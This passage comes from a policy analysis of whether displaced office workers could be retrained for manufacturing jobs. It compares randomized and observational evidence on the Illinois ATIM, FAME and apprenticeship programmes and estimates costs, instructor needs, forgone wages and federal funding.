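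WorkAdvance, a later programme that MDRC (2016) tested in a randomized trial, had better results. It combined training in a chosen industry with help moving up after the first job. Three of its four sites raised employment. Two sites, in Tulsa and north-east Ohio, worked with manufacturers, but they also trained people for transport or health care, so their results don't isolate the effect of factory training. In three other Ohio programmes, few people who trained for advanced manufacturing or construction got jobs in those industries, although the programmes raised employment overall.

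The clearest test of factory training is Accelerated Training for Illinois Manufacturing, which ran from 2012 to 2016 for people eligible for WIA, the predecessor of WIOA. It taught machining, welding, logistics and the maintenance of automated equipment. *Evaluation of Accelerated Training for Illinois Manufacturing (ATIM) Final Impact Report* (Betesh, Kim and colleagues, 2017) compared 514 applicants randomly assigned to the programme with 224 assigned to a control group that could still use ordinary WIA services. The table compares the programme with two longer routes into skilled factory work. The second row covers the Federation for Advanced Manufacturing Education (FAME), which began with Toyota in Kentucky and trains maintenance technicians.

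| Programme | Who gets in | Length | Who finishes | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Preferably tenth-grade reading and ninth-grade maths; interest in factory work; clean drug test | About 5 months | Nearly three quarters complete a course | About $5,000 more in total than the control group |
| FAME, Kentucky | Mostly recent school leavers with good test scores and a sponsoring employer | About 2 years, with 3 days a week of paid work | About four in five | About $98,000 five years later, against about $53,000 for other students |
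| Registered apprenticeship | Anyone an employer agrees to hire, usually with a high school diploma | 1 to 6 years, typically 4 for a machinist | Fewer than half | About $6,600 a year more in the sixth year |

The Illinois earnings figure comes from the state's jobs website, Illinois workNet (2018), and the length comes from the federal Pathways to Work Evidence Clearinghouse. The Kentucky figures come from a 2020 study by Opportunity America and the Brookings Institution, and the apprenticeship earnings come from a 2012 study of ten states.

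Only the Illinois result comes from a randomized trial. The FAME graduates probably differed from other students before they started, because employers had selected them, and the $45,000 gap must partly reflect that. Similarly, people who stay in an apprenticeship for years may have done well without it.

Even the Illinois trial's results overstate what training could do for office workers. Participants were 40 on average, about the right age for displaced clerks, but 80% were men and slightly more than half had already held a manufacturing-related job. Betesh and colleagues say that the long application process filtered out all but the most qualified and motivated people. Organisers had planned "bridge" classes for applicants with weak reading or maths but couldn't set them up in time, so they gave priority to stronger applicants. Office workers would have had little trouble with the reading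 test, but many would have started with no knowledge of factories.

About 71% of the Illinois trainees left the programme with a job, and 63% of those jobs were related to the training, so about 45% of all trainees found related work. The trainees' earnings and employment overtook the control group's in the second year. The strength of this evidence is in some doubt, because the clearinghouse gives the trial its top quality rating but says it cannot assess the effect on earnings.

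### What it would cost

McKinsey estimates that roughly 11 million people may have to change occupation by 2035. An average course in the randomized trials cost $13,000, so training all 11 million would cost $143 billion, or about $14 billion a year over a decade. The federal government now spends roughly $500 million a year on about 200,000 training vouchers through WIOA, so that budget would have to grow nearly thirtyfold. Such an increase is conceivable for a rich country, since the government already spends about $25 billion a year on Pell Grants, which help lower-income students pay for college.

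The cost per person is realistic for factory training. Illinois spent $9,991 on each participant, which the clearinghouse converts to $13,026 in 2024 dollars. Part of that paid for setting up a new programme, so a permanent one might cost less. But the average WIOA voucher is worth only about $2,500, so spreading current funding over more people would buy much shorter or cheaper courses than the ones researchers have tested.

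In the trials, offering people a training place raised their employment rate by an average of two to three percentage points. If that held for 11 million people offered places, only 220,000 to 330,000 more of them would be in work. Programmes as good as the best sector schemes would do much better, but no one has run one for millions of people.

Most of the 11 million would not go into factories, so moving people into factory work would cost less than retraining all of them. If displaced workers took one in ten factory hires, they would fill 360,000 jobs a year. If they all trained first and succeeded at the Illinois rate, the country would need to train about 800,000 people a year, at a cost of $10.4 billion. That is four times as many people as now receive vouchers for all occupations. Training them all would also be wasteful, because a line assembler needs weeks of practice, not a five-month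 course.

Training matters more for skilled jobs, but there are far fewer of them. Recent official projections show roughly 130,000 openings a year for machinists, tool and die makers, welders and industrial mechanics across all industries. If displaced workers filled half of them, which would be remarkable, that would be 65,000 people a year, or about 6% of those changing occupation. At the Illinois success rate, placing that many would mean training about 145,000 people a year, at a cost of $1.9 billion. A short course would only begin to teach most of these trades.

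### Instructors, employers and lost wages

Instructors would be hard to find even with enough funding. If one instructor taught 12 people at a time and ran two courses a year, 145,000 trainees would need about 6,000 instructors, along with workshops equipped with lathes and welding booths. The best candidates are experienced machinists and technicians, whom factories already struggle to hire, and a college would have to match their pay. The National Academies' *Retraining Workers for the Age of AI* includes a warning that, as tool and die makers and others in long-established trades retire, the country could lose its capacity to train new ones. Hiring skilled workers as instructors would also worsen the factories' shortage, at least until the first students graduate.

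Employers have to provide places too, and they are often reluctant. The Illinois programme planned to rely heavily on internships and on-the-job training, but employers worried about legal liability and government paperwork. Few trainees got a placement, although most who did completed it. Across WIOA in 2023–24, less than 10% of training involved paid work and only 2% involved an apprenticeship, the kind of training that seems to work best. The schemes that do sign up employers may mainly train those employers' existing workers. For instance, *Google moves upstream into workforce pipelines* (The Credential Weekly, 2026) reports that Google's charitable arm is paying for AI training for 40,000 manufacturing workers through FAME's network.

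A bigger programme could also look more successful than it is, because trainees may take jobs that other applicants would have got. A small trial can't measure this. In a 2013 study, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested for it among young, educated jobseekers in France by randomly varying the share who received job-placement help across 235 areas. Part of the gain came at the expense of similar people who received no help, especially where jobs were scarce. A factory course adds to total employment if the factory could not otherwise have filled the job, which is more likely for a machinist than for an assembler.

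Training may also work least well when jobs are scarce and people need it most. Hyman and colleagues found the largest gains when employers were short of workers, and the share of WIOA participants with a positive score on Jacobs and Canedy's index fell from 65% in 2020 to 48% in 2023. But Card, Kluve and Weber's review suggests larger effects when unemployment is high. For factory training, Milwaukee's experience supports the more pessimistic view, since manufacturers cut back sharply in recessions.

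For the trainee, the largest cost is usually lost income. Someone who could earn $38,600 a year as a new assembler gives up $19,300 by spending six months in class, which is more than the course costs. For 11 million people, the total would be about $212 billion. Jacobs also lists transport and childcare among the reasons people avoid training or drop out, and notes that almost 80% of WIOA training takes place entirely in person. Factory training would be hard to move online because skills like welding take hands-on practice.

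Paying trainees would help, but replacing half of those lost wages would cost about $10.6 billion a year over the decade, on top of the $14 billion for courses. Apprenticeships avoid most of the problem because apprentices earn a wage from the first day. The Job's *Getting to Work* describes recent Labor Department guidance that gives employers more flexibility over how long an apprenticeship lasts and how much prior experience counts. That might shorten the apprenticeship for someone who has worked in a plant's purchasing office and already knows its products, but it would do little for an insurance clerk.

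Federal budgets are not moving towards retraining on this scale. Work Shift reported that one House bill would have cut WIOA's core funding by about a third, to $2.6 billion, but expected the bill to meet resistance in the Senate. A later proposal would give registered apprenticeships $290 million, an increase of $5 million. The Trump administration is still about 300,000 short of its goal of a million active apprentices, and The Job's *Paying for Training* puts the increase at $17 for each additional apprentice needed.
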